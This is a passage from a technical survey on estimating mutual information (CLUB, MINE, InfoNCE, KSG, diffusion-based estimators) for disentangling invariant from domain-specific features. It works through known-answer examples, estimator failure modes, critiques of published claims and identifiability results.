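A lower bound is well suited to raising mutual information, because if the bound rises to 3 nats, the true value is at least 3. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that the true value falls, because the estimate can also drop when the critic gets worse. *FairEnc* (2026), which removes sensitive attributes from a model for detecting glaucoma, makes this argument for using upper bounds instead. *Multimodal Semantic Communication using Shared and Unique Representation Decomposition* (2026) describes using lower bounds such as MINE to maximise mutual information and an upper bound called CLUB to minimise it.

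Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, start from prediction. If z_d carries information about z_c, then the conditional density p(z_c | z_d) is higher on average for true pairs than for shuffled ones. Their measure is the difference in log density:

I_CLUB = E_true[log p(z_c | z_d)] − E_shuf[log p(z_c | z_d)]

Mutual information has the same first term as CLUB, but it subtracts the average of log p(z_c). Since p(z_c) is the average of p(z_c | z_d) over all z_d, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, CLUB subtracts no more than mutual information does and cannot fall below the true value. The excess is the KL divergence in the other direction, from shuffled pairs to true pairs, and it is zero only when the parts are independent.

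With learned features the conditional density is unknown, so Cheng and colleagues train a network q(z_c | z_d) to approximate it. The network outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve for z_c. Putting q in place of p gives the variational form, vCLUB:

I_vCLUB = E_true[log q(z_c | z_d)] − E_shuf[log q(z_c | z_d)]

This is no longer an upper bound in every case. Let q also stand for the joint density q(z_c | z_d) p(z_d). Then

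I_vCLUB − I(z_c; z_d) = KL(shuffled ‖ q) − KL(true ‖ q)

so vCLUB is an upper bound exactly when q is at least as close to the true pairs as to the shuffled ones. If it is closer to the shuffled ones, vCLUB is too low, but by no more than q's own error, KL(true ‖ q).

If q does not depend on z_d, the two averages in vCLUB are equal and the estimate is 0, no matter how much information z_c and z_d share. This can happen even when q is fully trained. If z_d changes the shape of the distribution of z_c but not its mean or variance, the best-fitting bell curve is the same for every z_d.

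Papers that use the method sometimes omit the condition. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tries to prove the bound for any q, but the bound does not hold for every q. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) states the inequality for a learned q without any condition.

A variant called NCE-CLUB does not assume a bell curve. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) trains a critic with InfoNCE, then subtracts its average score on shuffled pairs from its average score on true pairs. The best InfoNCE critic equals the log conditional density plus a term that depends on only one of the two variables. That term has the same average over both kinds of pairs, so it cancels and leaves CLUB. Here too, the estimate is an upper bound with the best critic,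 but is not guaranteed to be one with a partly trained critic.

### A case with a known answer

Suppose the two parts are single numbers that are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ. Their true mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.9, this is −½ ln 0.19 = 0.83 nats.

To calculate CLUB, note that z_c given z_d has mean ρz_d and variance 1 − ρ². The log density is a constant minus (z_c − ρz_d)² / (2(1 − ρ²)). The squared term averages 1 − ρ² over true pairs and 1 + ρ² over shuffled pairs, so

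I_CLUB = ((1 + ρ²) − (1 − ρ²)) / (2(1 − ρ²)) = ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.9 the result is 0.81/0.19 = 4.26 nats, about five times the true value, even though the conditional is exact.

| Correlation | True mutual information (nats) | CLUB with exact conditional (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 4.26 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 49.3 | 25 |

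CLUB is the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. One of these divergences is the mutual information. Close to independence the two are nearly equal, so the ratio of CLUB to the mutual information approaches 2.

An undertrained q instead lowers the estimate. If it predicts a mean of a·z_d and a variance of s², the same calculation gives vCLUB = aρ/s². Early in training, a might be 0.1 and s² might be 1. With ρ = 0.9, vCLUB would then be 0.09 nats, about a ninth of the true value, and so would not be an upper bound.

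Even a loose upper bound can work as a penalty, because a penalty only has to push the encoder in the right direction, not give an accurate estimate. In this example, CLUB and mutual information rise and fall together and reach zero at the same point. Because CLUB is an upper bound when the conditional is exact, a CLUB value of 0.01 then means the mutual information is at most 0.01.

The looseness does change how strongly the penalty pushes the parts toward independence. At ρ = 0.9, CLUB changes about ten times as fast as mutual information when the correlation changes, and near zero it changes twice as fast. A fixed weight λ_I therefore acts like a much larger one while the parts are strongly dependent. This hardly matters if the network can reach independence. Under confounding, the network has to trade independence against label information, and the exaggerated penalty makes it lose more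 of that information than the same weight on the true mutual information would.

### The training loop

With a lower bound such as MINE, one round of training has four steps:

1. Encode a batch of images into true pairs, and permute the z_d values to make shuffled pairs.
2. Hold the encoders fixed and change the critic so that the estimate rises. Repeat on further batches if the critic needs to catch up.
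3. Hold the critic fixed, compute the estimate again, multiply it by λ_I and add it to the other losses.
4. Change the encoders, decoder and classifiers so that the sum falls.

When the aim is to minimise mutual information, as in MIDNet, the critic and the encoders push the estimate in opposite directions, whereas both push it up when the aim is to maximise it. Even then, according to *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026), such estimators can make training unstable and lead to collapsed representations.

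With CLUB, the auxiliary network has an objective of its own:

1. Encode a batch of images into true pairs.
2. Hold the encoders fixed and change q so that log q(z_c | z_d) rises on the true pairs. This step uses no shuffled pairs.
3. Hold q fixed, compute vCLUB from true and shuffled pairs, multiply it by λ_I and add it to the other losses.
4. Change the encoders, decoder and classifiers so that the sum falls.

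Training q to assign higher likelihood to true pairs brings it closer to the true conditional distribution, which helps satisfy the condition for an upper bound. But every encoder update changes that distribution, so q is always slightly out of date. An encoder that changes quickly can lower the penalty by moving its features to regions where q, or MINE's critic, is wrong.

The main drawback is the time needed to keep the auxiliary network up to date. Müller and Berens trained MINE's critic on many additional batches after every encoder update. On chest X-rays, training took 52 minutes to converge, compared with 6 minutes for an ordinary network. On a simpler set of handwritten digits, it took 501 minutes instead of 1.

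The estimators also differ in how many pairs they use. For a batch of 128, InfoNCE and the full form of CLUB use all 128² = 16,384 combinations, while MINE needs only 128 true and 128 shuffled pairs. Cheng and colleagues also propose a sampled form of CLUB that draws one random partner for each image. On average it gives the same value as the full form, because CLUB averages log densities rather than taking the logarithm of an average. In their timing tests, MINE and sampled CLUB were the fastest.

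### How the estimators compared in 2020

Cheng and colleagues first tested the estimators on 20-dimensional Gaussian variables with known mutual information, which they varied from 2 to 10 nats. CLUB had the lowest bias, which is surprising for such a loose bound. At 10 nats, CLUB with the exact conditional would give 34 nats, while InfoNCE, which cannot exceed 4.16 nats with its batch of 64, would still be closer. CLUB's estimates with the learned q must therefore have been far below 34 nats, because an error in q partly cancelled the bound's overestimate. That error probably arose because q, a network with 15 hidden units that was retrained as the true value changed, fitted the conditional imperfectly.

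Cheng and colleagues next trained a classifier of handwritten digits while limiting how much information its representation kept about the image. The encoder added noise of a known form, so the exact conditional distribution was available. Sampled vCLUB, which uses a learned approximation of that distribution, had an error rate of 1.06%, compared with 1.12% for the exact form of CLUB and 1.17% for MINE. They suggest that sampled vCLUB did slightly better than exact CLUB because the extra noise helped the classifier generalise. The difference between sampled vCLUB and MINE is about 11 of the 10,000 test images.

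The third experiment penalised I(z_c; z_d) itself. The training data were labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain. One classifier predicted the category from z_c, and another predicted the domain from z_d. The experiment used no reconstruction or alignment loss. The table shows the percentage of target images classified correctly. MNIST, MNIST-M, USPS and SVHN contain digits, and CIFAR-10 and STL contain photographs of objects.

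| Source → target | Source images only | DANN | NWJ | MINE | InfoNCE | Fixed bell curve | Leave-one-out | CLUB | Sampled CLUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 59.9 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 88.4 | 85.5 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 93.7 | 94.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 76.7 | 77.1 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| USPS → MNIST | 63.4 | 73.0 | 91.1 | 94.8 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
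| SVHN → MNIST | 67.1 | 71.1 | 86.5 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 81.5 | failed | 89.7 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | – | – | 78.2 | 77.9 | 77.4 | – | 77.8 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| STL → CIFAR-10 | – | – | 71.0 | 70.5 | 69.4 | – | 69.2 | 71.8 | 72.3 |

The fixed bell curve and leave-one-out columns show two other upper bounds, both of which replace the unknown density of one part. The first uses a standard bell curve instead, and the second uses the average of the learned conditional density over the other pairs in the batch.

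Sampled CLUB matched or beat every other estimator on all six tasks. Its lead over the best estimator outside the CLUB family was 6.2 points on MNIST-M and 4.1 on SVHN, but at most 1.8 points elsewhere, and the comparison includes no measure of spread over repeated runs. The other two upper bounds did worse than all three lower bounds on MNIST-M, so CLUB's advantage cannot come only from being an upper bound. Training on SVHN with the leave-one-out bound failed for numerical reasons. CLUB avoids such problems by using a simple difference of averages, which may matter as much as being an upper bound.

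Accuracy on the target domain is also an indirect test, because it does not measure how independent the parts became. FairEnc later found that its own estimator, which uses a learned dictionary, removed sensitive information more effectively and more stably than CLUB.

### Estimators for use after training

Some estimators suit frozen features better than a training loop. The standard nearest-neighbour method, KSG, comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*. For each of N data points, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, counting two points as close only if they are close in both parts. It then counts how many points lie within that distance in z_c alone, n_c, and in z_d alone, n_d. The estimate is

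Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_c + 1) + ψ(n_d + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The estimate is thus roughly the logarithm of kN / (n_c n_d). Suppose N is 1,000 and k is 10. If the parts are independent, 100 neighbours in each part would produce about 10 in both, since a tenth of a tenth of 1,000 is 10, and the estimate is about 0. If 20 neighbours in each part are enough to produce 10 in both, the estimate is about ln 25 = 3.2 nats.

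KSG needs no training, but its counts change in jumps, so it gives no useful gradient for training an encoder. It also becomes less accurate when the parts have many coordinates. In Belghazi and colleagues' tests, KSG and MINE both matched the true value when each variable was a single number, but MINE was clearly more accurate when the variables had 20 coordinates.

Diffusion-based estimators borrow from image generators, which learn to turn noise into data. Such a network learns the score, the direction in which a noisy point becomes more probable most quickly. If z_d is informative about z_c, the score changes once z_d is given. Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, add up the squared difference over all levels of noise:

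I(z_c; z_d) ≈ ∫ (g_t² / 2) E‖s_t(z_c | z_d) − s_t(z_c)‖² dt

Here s_t is the score at noise level t, and g_t sets how quickly noise is added. The formula leaves out a small term that vanishes as the noising process gets longer. Errors in the learned scores can make the estimate too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but errors shared by both scores cancel.

Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *InfoBridge*, connect the two parts instead of adding noise until nothing is left. They draw random paths that start at z_c and end at z_d, for both true and shuffled pairs. From a point on the path, the time and the starting point, a network learns to predict the average direction and speed towards the end, called the drift. The estimate is

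I(z_c; z_d) = (1 / 2ε) ∫ E‖v_true − v_shuf‖² dt

where v_true and v_shuf are the two drifts and ε is the amount of randomness in the paths. This expression is exact if the drifts are, with no term left over.

Both methods must learn a generative model of the features, and each encoder update makes that model out of date. Foresti and colleagues note that both require more computation than earlier estimators. The extra computation is acceptable for measuring a finished representation once, but it adds up when repeated at every training step.

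### Substitutes for mutual information

Several common penalties have the same purpose but measure something other than mutual information. Gradient reversal, the technique behind DANN, trains a classifier to predict the domain from z_c. A layer between the encoder and this classifier passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. One update can then improve the classifier and change the encoder to make the domain harder to predict.

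This has a direct link to mutual information. If the classifier's average log loss is L, then

I(z_c; d) ≥ H(d) − L

where H(d) is the uncertainty about the domain. With two equally common scanners and a loss of 0.5 nats, z_c holds at least 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19 nats about the scanner. Gradient reversal therefore lowers a lower bound, and a weak classifier can make it look successful, just as a weak critic can with MINE. The technique can also train a critic: Sang and colleagues use it to update their critic and encoders in opposite directions.

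Distance correlation needs no auxiliary network. For a batch of N images, compute the distance between every two images in z_c, and do the same in z_d. Centre each table of distances by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back the overall average. Calling the results A and B,

dCov(z_c, z_d) = √( (1/N²) Σ A_ij B_ij )

dCor(z_c, z_d) = dCov(z_c, z_d) / √( dCov(z_c, z_c) · dCov(z_d, z_d) )

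The value is high when images that are far apart in one part tend to be far apart in the other. Like mutual information, it is zero for the full distribution exactly when the parts are independent. It lies between 0 and 1 and is not expressed in nats. With this penalty, Müller and Berens's network converged in 14 minutes on the chest X-rays.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity that is high when a and b are close:

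MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are independent draws from one distribution, and b and b′ are independent draws from the other. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. MMD can serve as an alignment loss, where minimizing it between the z_c of two domains gives z_c similar distributions in both.

Müller and Berens also tested MMD between z_c and z_d as a penalty to make them independent. But this penalty measures how much their distributions differ, not whether they depend on each other. If z_d is an exact copy of z_c, the penalty is zero even though the two are fully dependent. If they are independent but have different averages, the penalty is positive. In their benchmark, it separated z_c and z_d poorly. MMD can measure dependence if it instead compares true pairs of z_c and z_d with shuffled pairs, as the Hilbert–Schmidt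 independence criterion does.

Matrix-based measures calculate an entropy from similarities within a batch. Pei and colleagues use one for their penalty on I(z; d). They build a table K of kernel similarities between all images, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and define

S(K) = −log₂( sum of all squared entries of K )

I(z; d) = S(K_z) + S(K_d) − S(K_zd)

K_zd is the entry-by-entry product of the two tables, rescaled in the same way. Suppose the images are split evenly between two domains, and the domain similarity is 1 within a domain and 0 between domains. Then S(K_d) is 1 bit. The measure is correctly 0 bits if z is the same for every image and 1 bit if z encodes only the domain.

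However, the result depends on the kernel's width. If the kernel is so narrow that every image resembles only itself, S(K_z) and S(K_zd) are equal and the measure is 1 bit whatever z contains. If it is so wide that all images look alike, the measure is 0 even if z identifies the scanner.

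## Does a low estimate mean that the two parts are independent?

A low estimate of I(z_c; z_d) does not by itself show that the parts are independent. The estimate, and with it the training loss, can fall either because the parts share less information or because the estimator detects less of what they share.

### Lowering the estimate but not the information

With unlimited data, MINE's estimate falls short of the true value by the KL divergence between the true pairs and the critic's model of them. An encoder can therefore lower the estimate just by widening this gap.

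Suppose x is a standard normal variable in one part, and the encoder computes a number y for the other part. At first y = x + noise, where the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1. The mutual information between x and y is then ½ ln(1 + 1/0.01) = 2.31 nats. A critic that can compute any quadratic polynomial in x and y can capture all of it, because the log density ratio of jointly normal variables is quadratic.

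Suppose the encoder instead produces y = x² − 1 + noise. x still explains 99.5% of the variance of y, and their mutual information is still at least 1.67 nats. But the same type of critic gives an estimate of 0, however long it trains.

This happens because x and y have zero covariance, since E[xy] = E[x³] − E[x] = 0. Shuffling the pairs therefore doesn't change the averages of x², y² and xy, or the average of any quadratic score T. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log E_shuf[e^T] is at least E_shuf[T], which equals E_true[T]. The Donsker–Varadhan bound therefore cannot exceed 0.

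CLUB has the same problem if its learned conditional q(y | x) is a bell curve with a mean that is linear in x and a fixed variance. The best-fitting slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The covariance is 0 here, so the slope is also 0. The fitted q therefore does not depend on x, and vCLUB is 0.

| Measure, for y = x² − 1 + noise | Value |
|---|---|
| True mutual information | at least 1.67 nats |
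| Covariance | 0 |
| Donsker–Varadhan bound, best quadratic critic | 0 nats |
| vCLUB, best linear bell curve | 0 nats |
| CLUB, exact conditional | 200 nats |

The 1.67 nats come from I(x; y) = h(y) − h(noise), where h is the differential entropy, a measure of uncertainty for continuous variables. The entropy of x² − 1 is 0.78 nats, and adding noise cannot lower it, so h(y) is at least 0.78 nats. The entropy of the noise is −0.88 nats. Reducing the noise to 0.01 raises the true mutual information to at least 3.97 nats but does not change the three zeros in the table.

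A small neural network would easily learn this parabola, so these zeros come from the choice of critic and of q. But an encoder can produce much more complicated relationships, and its critic is always slightly out of date.

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, show how much the type of critic matters. They cubed one of two jointly normal variables, which does not change the mutual information because cubing is invertible. An estimator based on linear correlations was accurate before the change but failed afterwards, while InfoNCE with a neural critic gave almost the same results both times.

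### Covariance is not a substitute

The parabola is also a counterexample to a claim behind mDSDI, the method that gives both parts to the label classifier. Bui and colleagues treat minimising the covariance between the parts as equivalent to minimising their mutual information. Zero covariance implies independence when variables are jointly normal, but nothing in mDSDI's training makes the features jointly normal.

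Both parts can contain the whole label even when their covariance is zero. Suppose four equally common classes have z_c values of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and z_d values of −1, 3, −3 and 1. The products are 3, −3, −3 and 3, which add up to zero, so the covariance is zero. But either number identifies the class, so the parts share ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of information.

Bui and colleagues also tried a network that learns to tell true pairs from shuffled ones, which can detect this kind of dependence. They tried it to save memory, because the covariance matrix for one of their networks had 2,048 × 2,048 entries and training used about 30 GB. Accuracy varied more with this alternative, so they left it for future work. The covariance penalty may still improve classification, but mDSDI's accuracy is not evidence that its parts are independent.

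### What a limited sample can show

McAllester and Stratos proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020) that high mutual information is hard to certify. As Foresti and colleagues summarise the result, a lower bound computed from N samples can grow no faster than ln N if it must hold with high confidence for every possible distribution.

Suppose, for example, that x and y are equal in all of 10,000 pairs and no value occurs twice. The values could come from a continuous range, which would make the mutual information infinite. They could also come from a list of ten billion equally likely values, since 10,000 draws from that list would contain a repeat only about 0.5% of the time. The mutual information would then be ln 10¹⁰ ≈ 23 nats. A lower bound that has to be valid in both cases cannot exceed 23 nats, and ten times as much data would raise this limit by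 only a few nats.

Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, found a related problem with variance. MINE and NWJ both average e^T over shuffled pairs. If T is the exact log density ratio, this average should be 1, but with n shuffled pairs its variance is at least

(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true mutual information. For a batch of 128 and a true value of 10 nats, the standard deviation is at least 13, around an average of 1. At 0.1 nats, the minimum is only 0.03. Song and Ermon proposed limiting the critic's scores to a fixed range, a variant called SMILE. It has lower variance, but Abdelaleem and colleagues found that it began to overestimate when the true value was high.

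Song and Ermon also tested whether estimates have properties that mutual information always has. For example, corrupting an image further should not increase its estimated information about the original, and the estimate for two independent copies of a pair should be twice the estimate for one. Common estimators failed such tests. The tests don't require knowing the true mutual information, so researchers can apply them to real features.

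The true mutual information should be near zero after a successful split, but a failed split can also give a low estimate. If its parts share 50 nats, the estimate may still be only a few nats. Samples alone also cannot certify independence. If no value of z_c occurs twice in the data, z_d could be a very irregular function of z_c that fits every observed pair. Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that no estimator works well for all distributions without assuming smoothness. An estimate near zero therefore means only that a particular estimator detected no dependence in a particular sample.

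### How large the errors are

Foresti and colleagues measured these errors on data with known mutual information. The true mutual information between their synthetic variables ranged from 0 to 10 nats. They also made harder versions by passing correlated normal variables through invertible neural networks, which bend the data into shapes such as an S-curve without changing the mutual information. For image tests, they paired handwritten digits by class or by brightness. If two images have only their class in common and each image reveals its class, their mutual information equals the entropy of the class.

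No estimator was best in every setting. The nearest-neighbour method KSG did well with few dimensions, diffusion-based estimators did better with many dimensions and high true values, and critics did well on compressed image features. Critics remained accurate with as few as 500 samples if the true value was low. With 10,000 samples, the average error of MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE was still between 1.07 and 1.67 nats, mainly because the average includes cases where the true value is high. The table shows how the average error, in nats, depends on the true value.

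| Data and estimator | True value 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated normal, MINE | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.88 |
| Correlated normal, InfoNCE | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 3.89 |
| S-curve, MINE | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 2.63 | 6.99 |
| S-curve, InfoNCE | 0.00 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 3.19 | 7.39 |

The critics' estimates almost never indicated dependence between independent variables, but they often missed real dependence. On the S-curve, InfoNCE underestimated the mutual information by more than half a nat. This matters for a learned split because an encoder also maps its data into complicated shapes.

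On uncompressed digit images with a true mutual information of 0.5 nats, MINE was off by 0.24 nats and NWJ by 0.41. Both estimates were almost certainly too low, which would put NWJ's at about 0.09 nats. Yet 0.5 nats is as much information as two yes-or-no labels share when they agree in 95% of cases.

Compression made a large difference. Foresti and colleagues describe a complete failure on raw CIFAR-10 photographs, but when a trained network first reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE all came within 0.03 nats of the true value. This was a favourable test because the network had learned to recognise the class, which was the only thing the paired images had in common. Researchers looking for unknown leakage, however, don't know which features to keep.

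Compressing z_c and z_d separately can also hide their dependence. By the data processing inequality, it cannot increase the information they share and may reduce it. Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that it sometimes loses the shared signal. A high estimate after compression is therefore good evidence of dependence, but a low one may only mean that the compression discarded the shared information.

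Some estimates even fell when the true mutual information rose. Foresti and colleagues increased the size of each variable from 8 to 64 numbers, which raised the true value from 16 to 128 nats. KSG's estimate fell from 8.9 to 5.0 nats, so the more dependent pair looked less dependent. On the 16-number photograph features, KSG was accurate to 0.01 nats. A related estimator, WKL, had an error equal to the true value each time, as it would if it always returned zero.

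Diffusion-based estimators can also overestimate mutual information. When the true value was 8 nats, one version of MINDE estimated 360 nats from 100 samples and 8.1 nats from 10,000. Another version was off by 4 nats on photograph features that were independent. So a high estimate from these methods doesn't prove leakage either.

### When high-dimensional estimates can work

Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the number of measured dimensions matters less than the number of hidden factors that link the two variables. Each variable may have 500 coordinates, for example, while only ten hidden factors link them. They report reliable estimates for 500-dimensional data with as few as 256 samples when the structure is this simple. The estimate also requires a flexible enough critic and enough data to reveal the hidden factors.

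The proposed procedure can be added to different neural estimators. It includes a rule for stopping the critic's training before the critic overfits. It also repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data to measure how the result depends on sample size, then extrapolates the trend to correct for bias. The result comes with either a confidence interval or a warning that the estimate is unreliable. The procedure was validated on 40 standard synthetic datasets, noisy handwritten digits and photographs.

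Leakage in a split may well have the simple structure that this approach needs. If the data come from three scanners, for example, the scanner's identity is a single variable with three values, even if information about it is spread over 512 coordinates.

But unlike the data in these tests, the features in a trained split were optimized to produce a low estimate. Training with a mutual information penalty updates the encoder thousands of times to lower a particular critic's estimate, so any dependence that remains is likely to be of a kind that this critic detects poorly. An estimator that is accurate to 0.02 nats on correlated normal variables may be much less accurate on such features, so its benchmark error can't be used as a margin of error for the split.

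### Estimates offered as evidence of separation

*Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech* compares three sets of hand-crafted features, meant to describe emotion, language and speech disorders. No network was trained to separate them. It treats values below 0.15 nats as near-independence and concludes that near-perfect separation is possible in theory. These are its average estimates in nats:

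| Pair of feature sets | MINE | CLUB | KSG | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and language | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Emotion and disorder | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Language and disorder | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The study takes CLUB as an upper bound, but KSG is higher in all three rows. Either KSG is too high or CLUB is not an upper bound here, which is possible because CLUB uses a learned conditional distribution. The combined value is a weighted average of the three estimates, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement. The study also cites MINE never exceeding CLUB as confirmation of its estimates, although the study's method enforces this ordering.

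The stopping rule is another weakness. Training ends once MINE and CLUB have stayed within 0.1 nats of each other for at least seven passes through the data, and these pairs stopped after 8 to 16 passes. The study interprets this as fast convergence, but it could also happen if the two networks had learned almost nothing, since both estimates would then be close to 0. Running every pair for the full 100 passes would help distinguish the two explanations.

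The true values are also unclear. The emotion and disorder sets both include measures of voice quality, such as small irregularities in pitch. If each pair of feature sets comes from the same recording, both sets contain the same continuous measurements, so their mutual information should be very large. If the pairs combine recordings from different collections, the true value is zero regardless of the features. Neither case would show that emotion and speech disorders are nearly independent in a person's voice.

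Even if an estimate of 0.15 nats were accurate, the two parts would still be considerably dependent. Two jointly normal variables with a correlation of 0.51 have that much mutual information. If z_c contained 0.15 nats of information about which of two equally common scanners took an image, a classifier could use it to identify the scanner up to 77% of the time. Mutual information is also an average, so it can be low even when leakage is severe in a small group. If both parts perfectly identified the images from a scanner that supplied 1% of the data, and shared no other information, their mutual information would be only 0.056 nats.

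*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information estimates to support a method for industrial sensor data. The estimates measure how much information a representation contains about the domain and about the prediction target, not how much two parts share. For simulated jet engines, the raw inputs had 0.82 units of information about the domain and 0.22 about the target. After the method was applied, the values were 0.28 and 0.66. All the estimates come from the same neural estimator, which the paper does not name.

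The increase in task information cannot be real if both measurements describe the same data, because the encoder computes its representation from the raw inputs and the data processing inequality rules out any gain. Cao and colleagues also report increases of 40% to 200% on their three other datasets. The estimator probably missed much of the task information in the raw inputs and picked up more of it once the encoder had made it easier to detect.

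The decrease in domain information is more plausible. The representation has only 16 numbers, so domain information should be easier to detect there than in the raw inputs. But the task estimates show that this estimator can be very wrong, and 0.28 is not zero. If the two measurements used different data, for example if one included synthetic samples, the inequality would not apply, but then neither comparison would isolate the effect of the encoder.

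A higher estimate also does not prove that the features share more information. *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (Karatsiolis and Kamilaris, 2025) reports that adapting a digit classifier to changes in brightness raised MINE's estimate of the information shared by the two domains from 2.24 to 6.12. If MINE acts as a lower bound, the adapted features share at least 6.12. But the original features may have shared just as much in a form that was harder for the critic to detect.

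### Checking a finished split

A better test is to freeze the encoders after training and then train a new critic from a random start, preferably a larger one and for longer than the training loop allowed. The encoders can no longer change in response to the critic. If the new critic estimates 1.5 nats where the old one estimated 0.05, the penalty mostly made the dependence undetectable to the old critic rather than removing it.

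The final estimate should come from held-out data. A flexible critic can memorise which z_c goes with which z_d, so an estimate from 500 distinct training pairs could reach ln 500 = 6.2 nats even if the parts are independent. There should be separate sets of images for training the critic, deciding when to stop, and computing the estimate.

Using several estimators helps because they fail in different ways. Their results should not be averaged if some are lower bounds, because a near-zero estimate from a weak critic does not refute dependence detected with a strong critic on held-out data. Each estimator should also be run on shuffled pairs, where the true mutual information is zero, to reveal false alarms like MINDE's and show how much the estimates vary by chance.

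The remaining question is whether the estimator would have noticed a small leak. A known-answer test can measure this:

1. Shuffle the real features so that z_c and z_d are independent.
2. Add one new coordinate to each part, using pairs of normal numbers with a correlation of 0.43. The parts now share 0.10 nats.
3. Pass each part through its own fixed, invertible network, which spreads the new coordinate over all the others without changing the mutual information.
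4. Train a fresh critic and estimate the mutual information on held-out pairs.

If the estimator returns zero here, a zero on the real features does not rule out a leak of 0.10 nats. Repeating the test with stronger correlations shows how large a leak must be before the estimator detects it. A second version could use the parabola to check whether the estimator detects dependence without correlation.

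Passing this test does not prove independence, because the encoder may have learned to store shared information in a form that the estimator misses and the added signal does not imitate. When the domain labels are known, a probe that predicts d from z_c can separately check for domain information in z_c, which is the leakage that matters most.

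## What can theory guarantee about the separated parts?

Even if z_c and z_d are exactly independent, they may not separate invariant from domain-specific information. Suppose two numbers determine every image: c describes the anatomy, and s describes the scanner's contrast. They are independent standard normal variables. An encoder could output

z_c = (c + s) / √2 and z_d = (c − s) / √2

These are also independent standard normal variables, so I(z_c; z_d) = 0, and a decoder can rebuild the image perfectly from the pair. But each part is an equal mixture of anatomy and contrast. From either part, the best probe would predict whether c is above average with 75% accuracy.

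Below, c and s are the true factors behind the data, called content and style in this literature, and z_c and z_d are still the learned parts.

### Independence alone does not determine the split

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations make every new variable depend on every old one without changing their joint distribution. The distribution of images also stays the same, so no method that uses only the images can tell which variables are the true ones. For normal variables, the transformation can be a rotation, but the theorem also applies to distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

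This does not rule out success in practice, because real data may have a structure that suits a particular method. To check, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

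Domain labels supply some of the missing information. Suppose s averages 0 on one scanner and 3 on another, while c has the same distribution on both. The mixed z_c above averages 0 on the first scanner and 2.1 on the second, and an alignment loss would penalise the difference. Pairs of images that show the same anatomy on different scanners are even more informative, because the correct z_c is identical for both images while the mixed one differs. Zhang, Shen and Wang (2025) write in *Disentanglement of Variations with Multimodal Generative Modeling* that separating individual dimensions is hard in theory, but that separating shared from private information is feasible when several views have a common cause.

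### What pairs can guarantee

The main result for pairs comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. In their model, a function f produces an image x = f(c, s) and a second view x̃ = f(c, s̃) with the same content but altered style. An encoder block-identifies the content if

z_c = h(c)

for some invertible function h. Since h takes only c as input, z_c contains nothing else, and since h is invertible, z_c contains everything about c. The function h itself remains unknown.

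Their encoder g outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each content factor, and training minimises

L = E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is an alignment loss. H is the differential entropy, which is highest when the outputs are spread evenly. The proof has three steps:

1. The lowest possible loss is 0. Alignment cannot be negative, and the entropy cannot exceed 0, which it reaches only for a uniform distribution. An encoder that uses only c and spreads it evenly reaches both limits, so every other minimiser must do so too.
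2. A minimiser cannot depend on style. If changing s changed the output anywhere, some pairs would get different outputs with positive probability, and the alignment loss would exceed 0.
3. The encoder is therefore a smooth function that turns c into a uniform variable with the same number of dimensions. Such a function must be invertible.

The table shows this for one content factor and one style factor, both uniform between 0 and 1, where the second view has a new random style.

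| Encoder output | Alignment | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c / 2 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| (c + s) / 2 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.23 |
| s | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| a constant | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |
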